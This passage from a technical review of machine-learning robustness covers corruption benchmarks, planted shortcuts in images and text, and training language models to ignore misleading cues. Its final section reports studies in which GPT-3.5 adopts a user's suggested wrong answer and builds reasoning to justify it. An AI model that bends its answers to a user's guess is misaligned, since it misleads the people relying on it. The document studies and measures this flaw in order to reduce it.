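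The 4.8-point gain may somewhat overstate the benefit of training with noise. The researchers chose the noise strength using accuracy on ImageNet-C itself, so the held-out corruptions influenced the training. They also compared the trained network only with the starting network, not with one given the same amount of further training on clean images.

### Why noise training helps with blur but not fog

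*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern through spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as edges and grain. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it damages the fine detail most. Many kinds of blur also remove or change fine detail, but fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low frequencies.

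A network can classify pictures using only low frequencies, which carry coarse structure, or only high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures with most frequencies removed. With only low frequencies, the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, but the network still got over 30% right. With only high frequencies, people could see almost nothing in the pictures, but the network got over 50% right. If noise training makes a network rely less on fine detail, it should help against any corruption that damages fine detail and hurt against corruptions that damage coarse structure.

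Their results on CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, largely fit this prediction. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on shot noise (the graininess of photographs taken in low light) and from 57% to 80% on glass blur. It lowered accuracy from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on contrast. The prediction failed for motion blur, where accuracy fell from 81% to 77%.

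In a more direct test, the researchers put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies, and trained the network without noise. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 89%, while accuracy on fog fell from 90% to 82%. Relying less on fine detail was therefore enough to produce the same tradeoff as noise training.

The researchers tested whether training on low-frequency noise protects a network against fog, as it should if only frequency matters. They used "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training on it lowered accuracy on the benchmark's synthetic fog from 74% to 46% at the highest severity. The network did become more resistant to other low-frequency noise, so the training had worked, but the benefit did not transfer to fog.

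Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the information in natural images is in the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* gives the related explanation that random changes to low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of natural images.

 The 2021 paper adds that training a network to rely less on high-frequency features can also lower its accuracy on clean images considerably.

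### When the training set includes relatives of the held-out corruption

For each of 13 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues also trained a network on the others and tested it on the one left out, at the same severity. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 and fell by less than a percentage point on brightness. The gain was largest for impulse noise, where accuracy rose from 54% to 90%, and was only 0.6 points for fog.

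This is much better than the 11 to 14% that Geirhos and colleagues found with a similar design. Their training set also included a noise similar to the missing one, so training on a similar noise is not always enough. In the CIFAR-10-C experiment, the network that had not seen impulse noise had trained on both shot noise and speckle noise at matching severity, and the images were much smaller. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

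Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, found the same family structure when they trained networks on one corruption at a time and tested them on the rest. Training on a corruption tended to help with similar ones, while corruptions from different families could offset each other's gains. They also compared the weights of a network trained on a corruption with those of a network trained on clean pictures, after removing the part of the change that both had in common. The remaining differences were largest in the early layers, which process simple features such as edges, and were more alike for related corruptions. This fits the idea that a network adapts to particular kinds of low-level damage, since learning a general indifference to distortion would probably have produced more similar changes across families.

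### Measuring similarity

A distortion's family, such as noise or blur, is only a rough guide to which training will help, since training on noise helps more with glass blur than with other kinds of blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) replaced families with a numerical measure of how close a training set's augmentations (random edits to training images) come to a test corruption.

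1. Train a network with only the usual augmentations and use its last hidden layer to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. For any edit t, calculate how far it moves the features on average over 100 images: f(t) = average of [features of t(x) − features of x].
3. Average f over 100 random examples of the corruption, to find the corruption's centre.
4. Draw 100,000 random edits from the augmentation method and measure the distance from the corruption's centre to the nearest one.

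In symbols, with a for an augmentation and c for an example of the corruption,

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖.

Using the nearest edit instead of the average one reflects the fact that networks need only a few similar examples to learn to handle a corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture. A single method can therefore cover many different corruptions at once.

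To test the measure, the researchers trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple edits, five geometric and four affecting colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the two always rank the combinations in the same order. For impulse noise it was 0.90. One of the colour edits, solarizing, inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does, and combinations that included it came much closer to that corruption. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, so an augmentation method can reproduce the effect of a corruption even when its designers have carefully excluded the corruption itself.

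Popular augmentation methods may have done well on ImageNet-C because their transformations happened to resemble its corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns and several unusual kinds of noise. They chose the severities so that a network trained with only the usual augmentations made about as many errors on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 58.1%), and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the other methods performed.

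The table shows how many percentage points lower each method's error was than that network's, and what share of this reduction remained on the new corruptions.

| Method | What it does to training images | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Applies a learned mixture of edits | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | Blends differently edited copies | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
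| DeepAugment | Alters an image's internal representation in a network | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Combines the two | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Learned noise, small patterns | Adds noise from a trained generator | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints photographs in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds Gaussian noise to square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

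Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept far more of its advantage on the new corruptions. Methods that edit images in many ways generally kept more of their advantage than methods based on noise. The shares kept are approximate, partly because other research groups trained the learned-noise and DeepAugment networks with different settings. The new corruptions were probably not harder in general, because five other networks, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent increase in error on them.

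The averages depend heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. On the corruptions other than blue-noise samples (a kind of scattered dark pixels) and checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% of the network with only the usual augmentations. AugMix still did better, at 54.3%. Even the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix was inconsistent, reducing the error from 79% to 48% on single-frequency noise but only from 72% to 68% on plasma noise.

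### How far similarity explains transfer

The correlation across 512 combinations of edits could reflect the usefulness of particular edits, or something else other than similarity, but Mintun and colleagues also varied similarity within a single method. They drew 100,000 edits from AugMix and trained networks only on those closest to the test corruptions or only on those farthest away. About 100 of the closest edits were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, by up to about one point, while the farthest edits reduced accuracy by around five points. This is good evidence that similarity itself affects transfer. It also suggests that adding many dissimilar edits does little harm as long as some similar ones remain.

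However, the measure's correlation with error was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation. JPEG compression and pixelation were among the corruptions on which training with Gaussian noise helped most in Rusak and colleagues' experiment, and the frequency account explains those gains better. The measure also placed blue-noise samples far from ImageNet-C, although they resemble impulse noise and all the augmentation methods reduced the error on them. People can make the opposite mistake and judge corruptions too similar, as they did with uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Matching a corruption's frequencies can also fail, as it did with fog noise. Developers therefore cannot rely on any single measure of similarity to predict which held-out corruptions a network will handle.

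These experiments are several years old, and most used convolutional networks, the dominant architecture of the 2010s, trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. The approach is still in use: *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares people and networks on the images from the 2018 experiment, including ResNet-50s trained on one distortion and tested on all the others. This kind of experiment is harder to repeat with current vision models, because their training images come from the web and may already include the distortion that a researcher wants to hold out.

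Mintun and colleagues recommend that developers who can control the training data divide corruptions, like any other data, into separate sets for training, tuning and testing. The corruptions in each set have to differ from those in the others in more than name, but the extra corruptions that ImageNet-C supplies for tuning closely resemble those in its test.

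## Experiments with known shortcuts in images and text

Unlike blur, a planted shortcut leaves the core feature intact, so a network that fails when the shortcut points to the wrong label has learned to rely on the shortcut instead of the core feature. Researchers can set the strength of each shortcut, address some of them in training, and measure how the network performs when the others point to the wrong label.

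### Rebalancing one known shortcut

Experiments usually start with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its training pictures, about 5%, have mismatched birds and backgrounds: 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Two common methods make more use of these pictures.

Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) together with the dataset. It minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

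minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the method keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by exp(η L_g) at every step and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. With η = 0.01, if the losses stayed the same for 500 steps, the last group would end up with about 90% of the weight. In real training its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weight then shifts to whichever group is doing worst.

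Like importance weighting, GroupDRO has little effect once a large network fits every training picture, so Sagawa and colleagues combined it with strong regularisation or early stopping.

The other method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. It takes an ordinarily trained network and replaces only the last layer, a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. To do this, it draws subsets of held-out data in which all groups are equally common, fits a new last layer to each subset and averages the results.

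DFR can work only if the earlier layers already extract the core feature. Alavi tested this by retraining only the last layer on pictures with the shortcuts randomised. For a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on a version of Waterbirds, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network trained from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, retraining the last layer gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network. The second network had never learned to represent the animals well, so retraining its last layer was not enough.

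The table gives Alavi's results on the original Waterbirds, in per cent. All four networks started from the same pre-trained ResNet-50. For the last row, the background of each training picture was replaced with a random one, using exact outlines of the birds.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions that change when the background is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0 | 74.1 | 13.1 |
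| GroupDRO | 96.5 | 86.3 | 9.6 |
| DFR | 93.8 | 92.2 | 8.4 |
| Random backgrounds | 97.9 | 94.0 | 1.5 |

All three methods help with the bias they target. They differ in how much they reduce reliance on the background. DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points, yet swapping the background still changed 8.4% of its predictions, and it lost 4 points of average accuracy. Evening out the errors between groups is easier than making a network ignore the background. The comparison somewhat favours random backgrounds, since they require exact outlines of every bird, and Alavi did not tune the competing methods. (Sagawa and colleagues' lower figure for ordinary training, 60.0%, came from different training settings.)

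### A small balanced set against a large biased one

Pre-training on a large general dataset might seem to make rebalancing unnecessary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They prove that in logistic regression, if the training inputs do not vary in every possible direction, gradient descent from starting weights w_start ends at

w = w_data + (the part of w_start perpendicular to the training inputs),

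where w_data depends only on the training data for the task. Pre-training supplies w_start, so it affects the model only in directions in which the training inputs do not vary. A shortcut in the training data does vary there, so those data alone determine how much the model relies on it.

Large networks behaved similarly when Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet photographs. In one experiment, half the training pictures had a tint specific to their class, the rest had random tints, and every test picture had a random tint. Pre-trained networks did about as well on the test as expected of networks trained from scratch with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. When only the test pictures were tinted, the pre-trained networks did much better than that. Pre-training therefore helped with tints that were new at test time but not with a shortcut already in the training data. When 90% of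 the training pictures had class-specific tints, however, pre-training helped somewhat, perhaps because the pre-trained networks learned more from the few counterexamples.

Their main experiment on balanced data used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. In CelebA 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. The researchers took 32 portraits of women and used an image generator to change blond hair to another colour, or other colours to blond. The generator sometimes altered skin tone or eye colour too, so they kept only the changes inside the outline of the hair. This gave 64 pictures in 32 pairs, with the pictures in each pair differing only in hair.

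They then fine-tuned CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images from the web. Fine-tuning on the 64 pictures gave high accuracy and much greater robustness than fine-tuning on all 162,770 training portraits in CelebA. These results were averaged over 64 random choices of pictures. Although the small set contained no men, the pre-trained network learned to classify men's hair, and did so better than networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data. Networks trained from scratch also needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy.

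A simpler set of 64 unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also made the pre-trained network robust, though the edited pairs worked better. Small balanced sets can therefore be effective when pre-training already provides useful features. Pre-training and DFR also corrected mostly different mistakes on satellite photographs, where the task was to classify later images accurately in every region of the world. Using both corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone.

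The hair experiment also avoids a major limitation of targeted training, which is that the developer has to list the biases to address. Replacing the background behind a bird addresses only the background. Changing only the hair and the label makes every other attribute, including age, gender, clothing and lighting, equally common in both classes. However, the method requires an edit that changes the whole core feature and nothing else. Hair colour suits it unusually well because hair occupies one region that a mask can isolate.

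Editing the shortcut worked badly on the same task. Alavi tried to use a generator to alter attributes that an automatic search had linked to the network's mistakes, including signs of gender such as beards. Worst-group accuracy averaged 42.8% over three complete runs, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training. In two of those runs, an automatic check rejected every proposed kind of edit, so the network was left unchanged. DFR reached 89.9% on this task using existing portraits and group labels.

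### UrbanCars and the shortcut that remains

These methods address one known shortcut at a time, but real photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study two at once. The task is to classify a car's body as an urban or a country type. Each car stands in front of an urban or rural background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training pictures. If mismatches occur independently, only about 10 of the 4,000 training pictures in each class have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

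In figures Alavi quotes from Li and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network had 97.6% accuracy on data like its training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. The last drop is far larger than the other two combined (26.5 points). When only one shortcut is misleading, the other still helps the network reach the right answer, so testing them separately hides much of the problem.

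Li and colleagues found that mitigating one shortcut could increase reliance on another, which is the Whac-a-Mole effect that the linear model predicts. In 2026, Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars using the original generator with small changes and compared several methods. The accuracies below are percentages calculated from the published differences.

| Training | Data like the training set | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
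|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 37.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 92.2 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| GroupDRO | 95.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| DFR | 94.2 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Random backgrounds and objects | 97.3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 97.8 |

Just Train Twice doesn't use a list of shortcuts during training. It trains a network briefly, finds the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains again with far more weight on them. On UrbanCars, this more than doubled accuracy where both shortcuts, the background and an object, mislead. Where only the object misleads, accuracy fell by almost 13 points, and accuracy on ordinary data also fell. Accuracy rose slightly where only the background misleads, so a developer who tested only that shortcut would have missed the drop on the other.

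GroupDRO and DFR received labels for both shortcuts, and neither had such a loss, so the Whac-a-Mole effect can be avoided when both shortcuts are labeled. The size of the effect for Just Train Twice is uncertain because Alavi made only three runs and the method's results varied by several points. But the direction agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, so this is a partial replication.

The choice of tuning data can conceal the same problem. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, compared seven mitigation methods on datasets with several sources of bias. The methods still exploited biases that had not been specified, and their performance depended heavily on the data used to choose their settings. If the tuning set includes groups where a known shortcut misleads, choosing the best-scoring settings itself targets that shortcut,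 but it doesn't help with a shortcut missing from the group labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found their CelebA results sensitive to settings. They chose settings using accuracy averaged equally over the two hair classes, because it predicted worst-group accuracy better than plain accuracy did.

### Covering shortcuts one at a time

Alavi's experiments show most clearly how partial coverage affects neural networks, because they cover different combinations of shortcuts during training and then test every combination of misleading ones. The numbers need independent confirmation because they come from an unreviewed, single-author preprint, and AI tools helped design the experiments and interpret the results.

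One experiment added a second shortcut to Waterbirds, a faint stock-photo watermark. In training, the background matched the bird in 95% of pictures and the watermark matched it in 90%. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified 97.3% of pictures where only the watermark didn't match and 91.9% where only the background didn't, but only 66.5% where neither did.

Covering only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, because a helpful background had previously outweighed the watermark in some of them. Covering only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, while accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2% and barely changed accuracy on data like the training set (98.5%,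 down from 98.9%).

Stronger networks relied less on these shortcuts but still used them. Across six pre-trained networks, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 54.7% for a small ResNet to 85.4% for a large version of CLIP. Covering both shortcuts raised it to between 97.1% and 99.4%.

Partial coverage did much worse on a harder task. Alavi took small pictures of cats and dogs and added eight marks, such as coloured patches, stripes and faint textures, each matching the label 95% of the time. A network trained from scratch can classify the animals correctly from their appearance only about 73% of the time, so every mark is a better predictor than the core feature. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The middle columns are averages over pictures in which at least one mark from one half of the set doesn't match the label and all the marks from the other half do.

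| Marks covered | Data like the training set | Only marks 1–4 mislead | Only marks 5–8 mislead | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| 1–4 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| 5–8 | 98.7 | 48.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| All eight | 72.6 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 68.6 |

Covering the first four marks reduced accuracy by 42.4 points when the only misleading marks were among the other four. Of the 15 such combinations, 11 became significantly worse and none improved. The remaining four each had only one misleading mark, which the other three uncovered marks could still outweigh. Accuracy rose by just 2 points when all the misleading marks were covered ones, and worst-group accuracy stayed at zero.

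This experiment provides direct evidence about transfer, which the linear model rules out by design. A neural network could have learned to ignore marks in general, but this one showed no sign of having done so. Training still strongly rewarded it for using the uncovered marks, because they matched the label in 95% of its training pictures. The result shows that covering some shortcuts does not protect a network from others that remain useful in the same training data. It is weaker evidence about cues that are absent from the targeted training data.

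In an earlier version with four marks, Alavi tested the theory in more detail by training networks with all 16 possible sets of covered marks. When covering one more mark significantly changed a group's accuracy, the change was in the predicted direction 97.6% of the time. The theory wrongly predicted that covering another mark would have no effect in groups where every misleading mark was already covered. Accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points on average, because some of the animals are hard to recognise and the networks had been using the helpful marks to classify them correctly.

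With four marks, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% and DFR reached 43.6%, while training on edited pictures reached about 71%. All four marks mislead in about 1 in 160,000 pictures, and the training set had 8,000, so it probably had no examples of this group to reweight. Edits can create the missing combinations. This advantage of synthetic data grows with the number of shortcuts, because pictures in which all of them mislead become extremely rare.

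### Shortcuts in text

The clearest text example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. When most words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS challenge set in 2019 to expose this reliance on shared words, using 30,000 sentence pairs that test three related shortcuts.

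- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The friend of the senators danced" does not imply "The senators danced".
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "Unless the train stops, the guard will wave" does not imply "The train stops".

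The hypothesis follows in half the pairs, so a model that always uses the shortcut scores 50%. In Alavi's experiments, BERT scored 59.0% after ordinary training on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. It was right on only 20.0% of the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, and therefore on about 98% of the rest.

A low score like this could mean that the training data lacked the right examples or that the model can't learn the distinction. In 2019, Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a way to tell which, called inoculation by fine-tuning. The researcher fine-tunes the trained model on a small number of challenge examples, then tests it on new challenge examples and on the original test set. If the model does well on both, the original training data probably lacked examples of this kind. If it still fails the challenge, the weakness probably lies in the model or the way it learns.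 If it improves on the challenge but gets worse on the original test, the two datasets probably differ in some other way, such as how often each label occurs.

Inoculation is a way to diagnose why a model fails, and a good result can be mistaken for general robustness. The new challenge examples resemble those the model has just trained on, and HANS sentences are built from templates, so the model may have learned only the templates. Success supports the claim that training on an anticipated bias helps with that bias, but doesn't test whether it helps with held-out ones.

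#### Editing the text that determines the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people revise film reviews and sentence pairs just enough to change the correct label. The training set included both the original and revised texts, each with its own label. This is the same idea as changing only the hair in a portrait, since whatever people leave unchanged appears equally often with both labels.

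In text, however, the core feature is usually spread over many words and phrases. Suppose editors turn negative reviews into positive ones mainly by replacing adjectives. A phrase such as "I kept checking my watch" is real evidence of boredom, but if the editors leave it in both versions, it agrees with the label only half the time in the edited pairs, so its log-odds are zero. The model learns to ignore such useful evidence along with the shortcuts.

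Joshi and He found this problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). The edits generally changed features that a model should rely on, but they covered too few of them. Training on the pairs could prevent models from learning other useful features and could even strengthen existing shortcuts. Joshi and He recommended more varied edits. People writing counterfactual edits therefore don't need to list every shortcut, but they have to change every part of the text that properly determines the answer.

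#### Twelve ways of rewriting a sentence

Alavi instead used a language model to rewrite sentence pairs without changing the correct answer. The twelve families of rewrites included raising or lowering word overlap, adding or removing negation, changing names and changing style. A separate model filtered out rewrites that seemed to change the answer. After ordinary training, BERT trained for another 12,000 steps on data that included rewrites.

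Using all twelve families raised the HANS score from 59.0% to 64.7% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged (84.6% to 84.5%). Three methods that tried to select the most useful families reached 62.8%, 62.4% and 62.3%, so broad coverage worked at least as well as selecting families automatically. One selective method also showed a Whac-a-Mole pattern. The first family it chose, which made hypotheses wordier, lowered the score to 56.6%, and the score recovered only as the method added more families.

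The gain is modest. After training on all twelve families, BERT was still right on only 31.7% of the HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. The gain is some evidence of transfer, because the families hardly covered the shortcut that HANS tests. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise but the hypothesis did not follow. However, Alavi's comparison has no control trained for 12,000 more steps on unedited pairs, and longer training clearly mattered, since the score was only 59.4% after 4,000 steps on the same rewrites.

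Targeting the known shortcut worked better. Alavi combined BERT during training with a small model that saw only features such as word overlap. The small model already accounted for what overlap could predict, so training pushed BERT more toward learning the rest. Tested without the small model, BERT scored 69.8% on HANS and 58.5% on the pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

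The advantage of using all twelve families did not hold for other models. DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, scored 77.3% after ordinary training, 79.3% with all twelve families, and 78.6% and 79.7% with the two selective methods. A small Qwen model scored 67.7% after ordinary training, 68.7% with all twelve families, and slightly more with the selective methods. A larger Qwen model, which Alavi did not train on MNLI, scored 82.2% from instructions alone, although it was less accurate than BERT on ordinary MNLI pairs. Much of a model's resistance to this shortcut therefore seems to depend on its earlier training.

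Interactions between shortcuts are also a concern when a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, lists these interactions as an open problem and notes that they are harder to study when some of the shortcuts are unknown.

### When partial coverage is worth having

The value of partial coverage depends on how often each combination of misleading shortcuts occurs in production. On two-shortcut Waterbirds, covering the background gained 26.9 points on pictures where both shortcuts misled and lost 3.8 points where only the watermark did. If only these two groups mattered, covering the background would help overall unless watermark-only pictures were more than about seven times as common as pictures where both misled. In data like the training set they are about 19 times as common, so any overall benefit would have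 to come from pictures where only the background misleads. The case for covering backgrounds is much stronger if they become unreliable in production.

The strength of the core feature matters just as much. Pre-trained networks recognise birds well, so they usually still perform well with one shortcut uncovered. In the cat and dog pictures, the network relied much more on the uncovered marks than on the animal, and covering half of them barely helped. Covering all eight reduced accuracy on data like the training set from 99.9% to 72.6%. If production mixed such data with pictures in which every mark misleads, full coverage would raise overall accuracy only if the misleading pictures made up more than about 28% of the total. Developers in this position would probably do better to improve the features first, for instance through pre-training, and then try to remove shortcuts.

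Imperfect edits also do more damage when coverage is partial. Alavi deliberately included edits that replaced the bird with one of the other type but kept the old label. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits bad in this way lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Under the linear theory, the model should tolerate up to 10% bad edits here if the two classes are equally common, but only 3% if one class makes up 21% of the data, as it did. The lower figure fits the result, though Alavi made this correction only after seeing it. With both shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% when 10% of the edits were bad. It was 96.9% without the consistency term, the part of the training objective that rewards giving the same answer before and after an edit, which is harmful when the edit has changed the correct answer.

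Outside constructed datasets, developers rarely have exact outlines or separate layers to edit. When Alavi used an image generator, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, although some of them were meant to change other things. With the generated edits, worst-group accuracy on two-shortcut Waterbirds reached 78.9%, compared with 98.0% for exact edits and 66.5% for ordinary training. On UrbanCars it was 72.0%, compared with 94.1% and 20.0%. These are useful gains, but even after a developer has listed a shortcut and trained on thousands of edits, the edits can still largely fail to cover it.

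It is hard to find every shortcut by testing one at a time. With eight marks present, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the network's predictions, because the other seven still gave the answer. A search that looked for changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A search that measured how much each edit changed the network's score for its answer, even when the answer stayed the same, found all eight in every run, though someone still has to think of each edit to test.

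## Experiments with misleading cues given to language models

In the cat and dog experiments, uncovered marks still predicted the label in the training data, so training continued to reinforce their use. In experiments with language models, the held-out cues usually don't appear in the targeted training at all, and any tendency to follow them comes from the model's earlier training. This gives the model a fairer chance to learn to ignore irrelevant text in general.

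### Training on a user's guess

Chua and colleagues call their method bias-augmented consistency training. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants.

1. The researchers give GPT-3.5 the question on its own and ask it to reason step by step. It reasons that oil spills typically reduce nutrients, and it chooses A. They save this response.
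2. They pick one of the answer options at random and add a sentence such as "I think the answer is (B)". Given a cue towards B, the untrained model argued that oil can break down and increase nutrients overall, and it chose B.
3. They train the model to produce the saved response, including the reasoning, when it receives the question with the cue.

The saved responses aren't always correct. On the training datasets, GPT-3.5's step-by-step answers were right between 59% and 91% of the time, and the model learns to repeat the wrong ones too. The researchers choose the suggested option at random, so it doesn't help predict which response the model should give. This is the theoretical condition for learning to ignore a cue.

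The training set contained 10,000 prompts with cues and 10,000 ordinary instructions, which the researchers included to preserve the model's general behaviour. Half of the prompts with cues asked for reasoning and half asked for only an answer. The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the cue and varied its place in the prompt. They also added a negative form in which the user rejects the correct answer, so part of the training rewarded disagreeing with the user. They trained eight copies of the model and averaged the results. The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions.

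### Transfer to eight other cues

The table gives the biased reasoning rate in per cent. The control is the copy of GPT-3.5 trained on its own answers to prompts without cues. The last column shows how much lower the trained model's rate was than the control's, calculated from the rounded rates.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Trained on guesses | Reduction against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
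| User suggests an answer (in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 81% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 56% |
| The model seems to have already given a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 | 22% |
| A worked example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 64% |
| A faulty argument supports a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 18% |
| A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 38% |
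| Examples suggest judging a bet by its outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 24% |
| An irrelevant fact mentions a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Order of two texts that the model compares | 51 | 48 | 49 | −2% |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 | 29% |

On the held-out cues, the average rate fell by 16 points, from 43% to 27%. It fell by 5 points in the control, which was trained without any cues, so 11 of the 16 points, or about two thirds, come from training on the user's guess. The proportion is similar for the trained cue, where 13 of the 20 points remain after subtracting the control's drop.

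Training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 13 points and the average effect of the held-out cues by 11, but the held-out cues had a much stronger effect to begin with. Relative to the control, training removed 81% of the trained cue's effect and 29% of the held-out cues' average effect. By that measure, a little over a third of the benefit transferred to the held-out cues.

The benefit varied widely, and similarity to the trained cue doesn't explain it well. A worked example with a wrong answer and an earlier wrong answer from the model both include a claim that a particular option is correct, as a user's guess does, but training reduced the effect of the first by 64% and of the second by only 22%. The black squares include no such claim, yet training reduced their effect by 38%. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern either.

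Faulty arguments still misled the trained model most of the time. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies the arguments' flawed steps, whereas most of the other cues draw it towards an option without supplying any reasoning.

Training had no effect on bias from answer position. In that test, the model judges which of two texts is better, and the bias rate is how often its verdict changes when the texts swap places. The cue is the order of the texts, so the prompt contains no sentence for the model to disregard. A developer also could not use the same method to target this bias directly, because every prompt has to put one text first and there is therefore no version without the cue.

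Variety in the training cues mattered a lot. Chua and colleagues also trained a model on a single wording of the user's guess and compared the ratio of the rate after training to the rate before. On the held-out cues, the ratio was 0.63 with the full set, 0.80 with the single wording, and 0.88 for the control, so the single wording gave only about a third of the full set's advantage over the control. The number of examples mattered less. The ratio was still 0.66 when cue prompts made up 2,000 of 100,000 training examples.

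In another experiment, Chua and colleagues tested whether the model had become less sensitive to irrelevant features in general. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, using slang, typing errors or unnecessary background, and used entropy to measure how much the model's answers varied across the paraphrases. A model that gives the same answer to all ten has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that answers A seven times, B twice and C once has an entropy of 1.16 bits. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits before training. Both the trained model and the control averaged 1.10, so learning to disregard users' guesses did not make the model's answers more consistent across wordings. GPT-4 averaged 0.76, which shows that there was room for improvement.

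The training reduced accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control. The model got worse at tasks that require following odd-looking instructions, such as repeating a text exactly, including its small mistakes. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had started to ignore instructions that only looked misleading.

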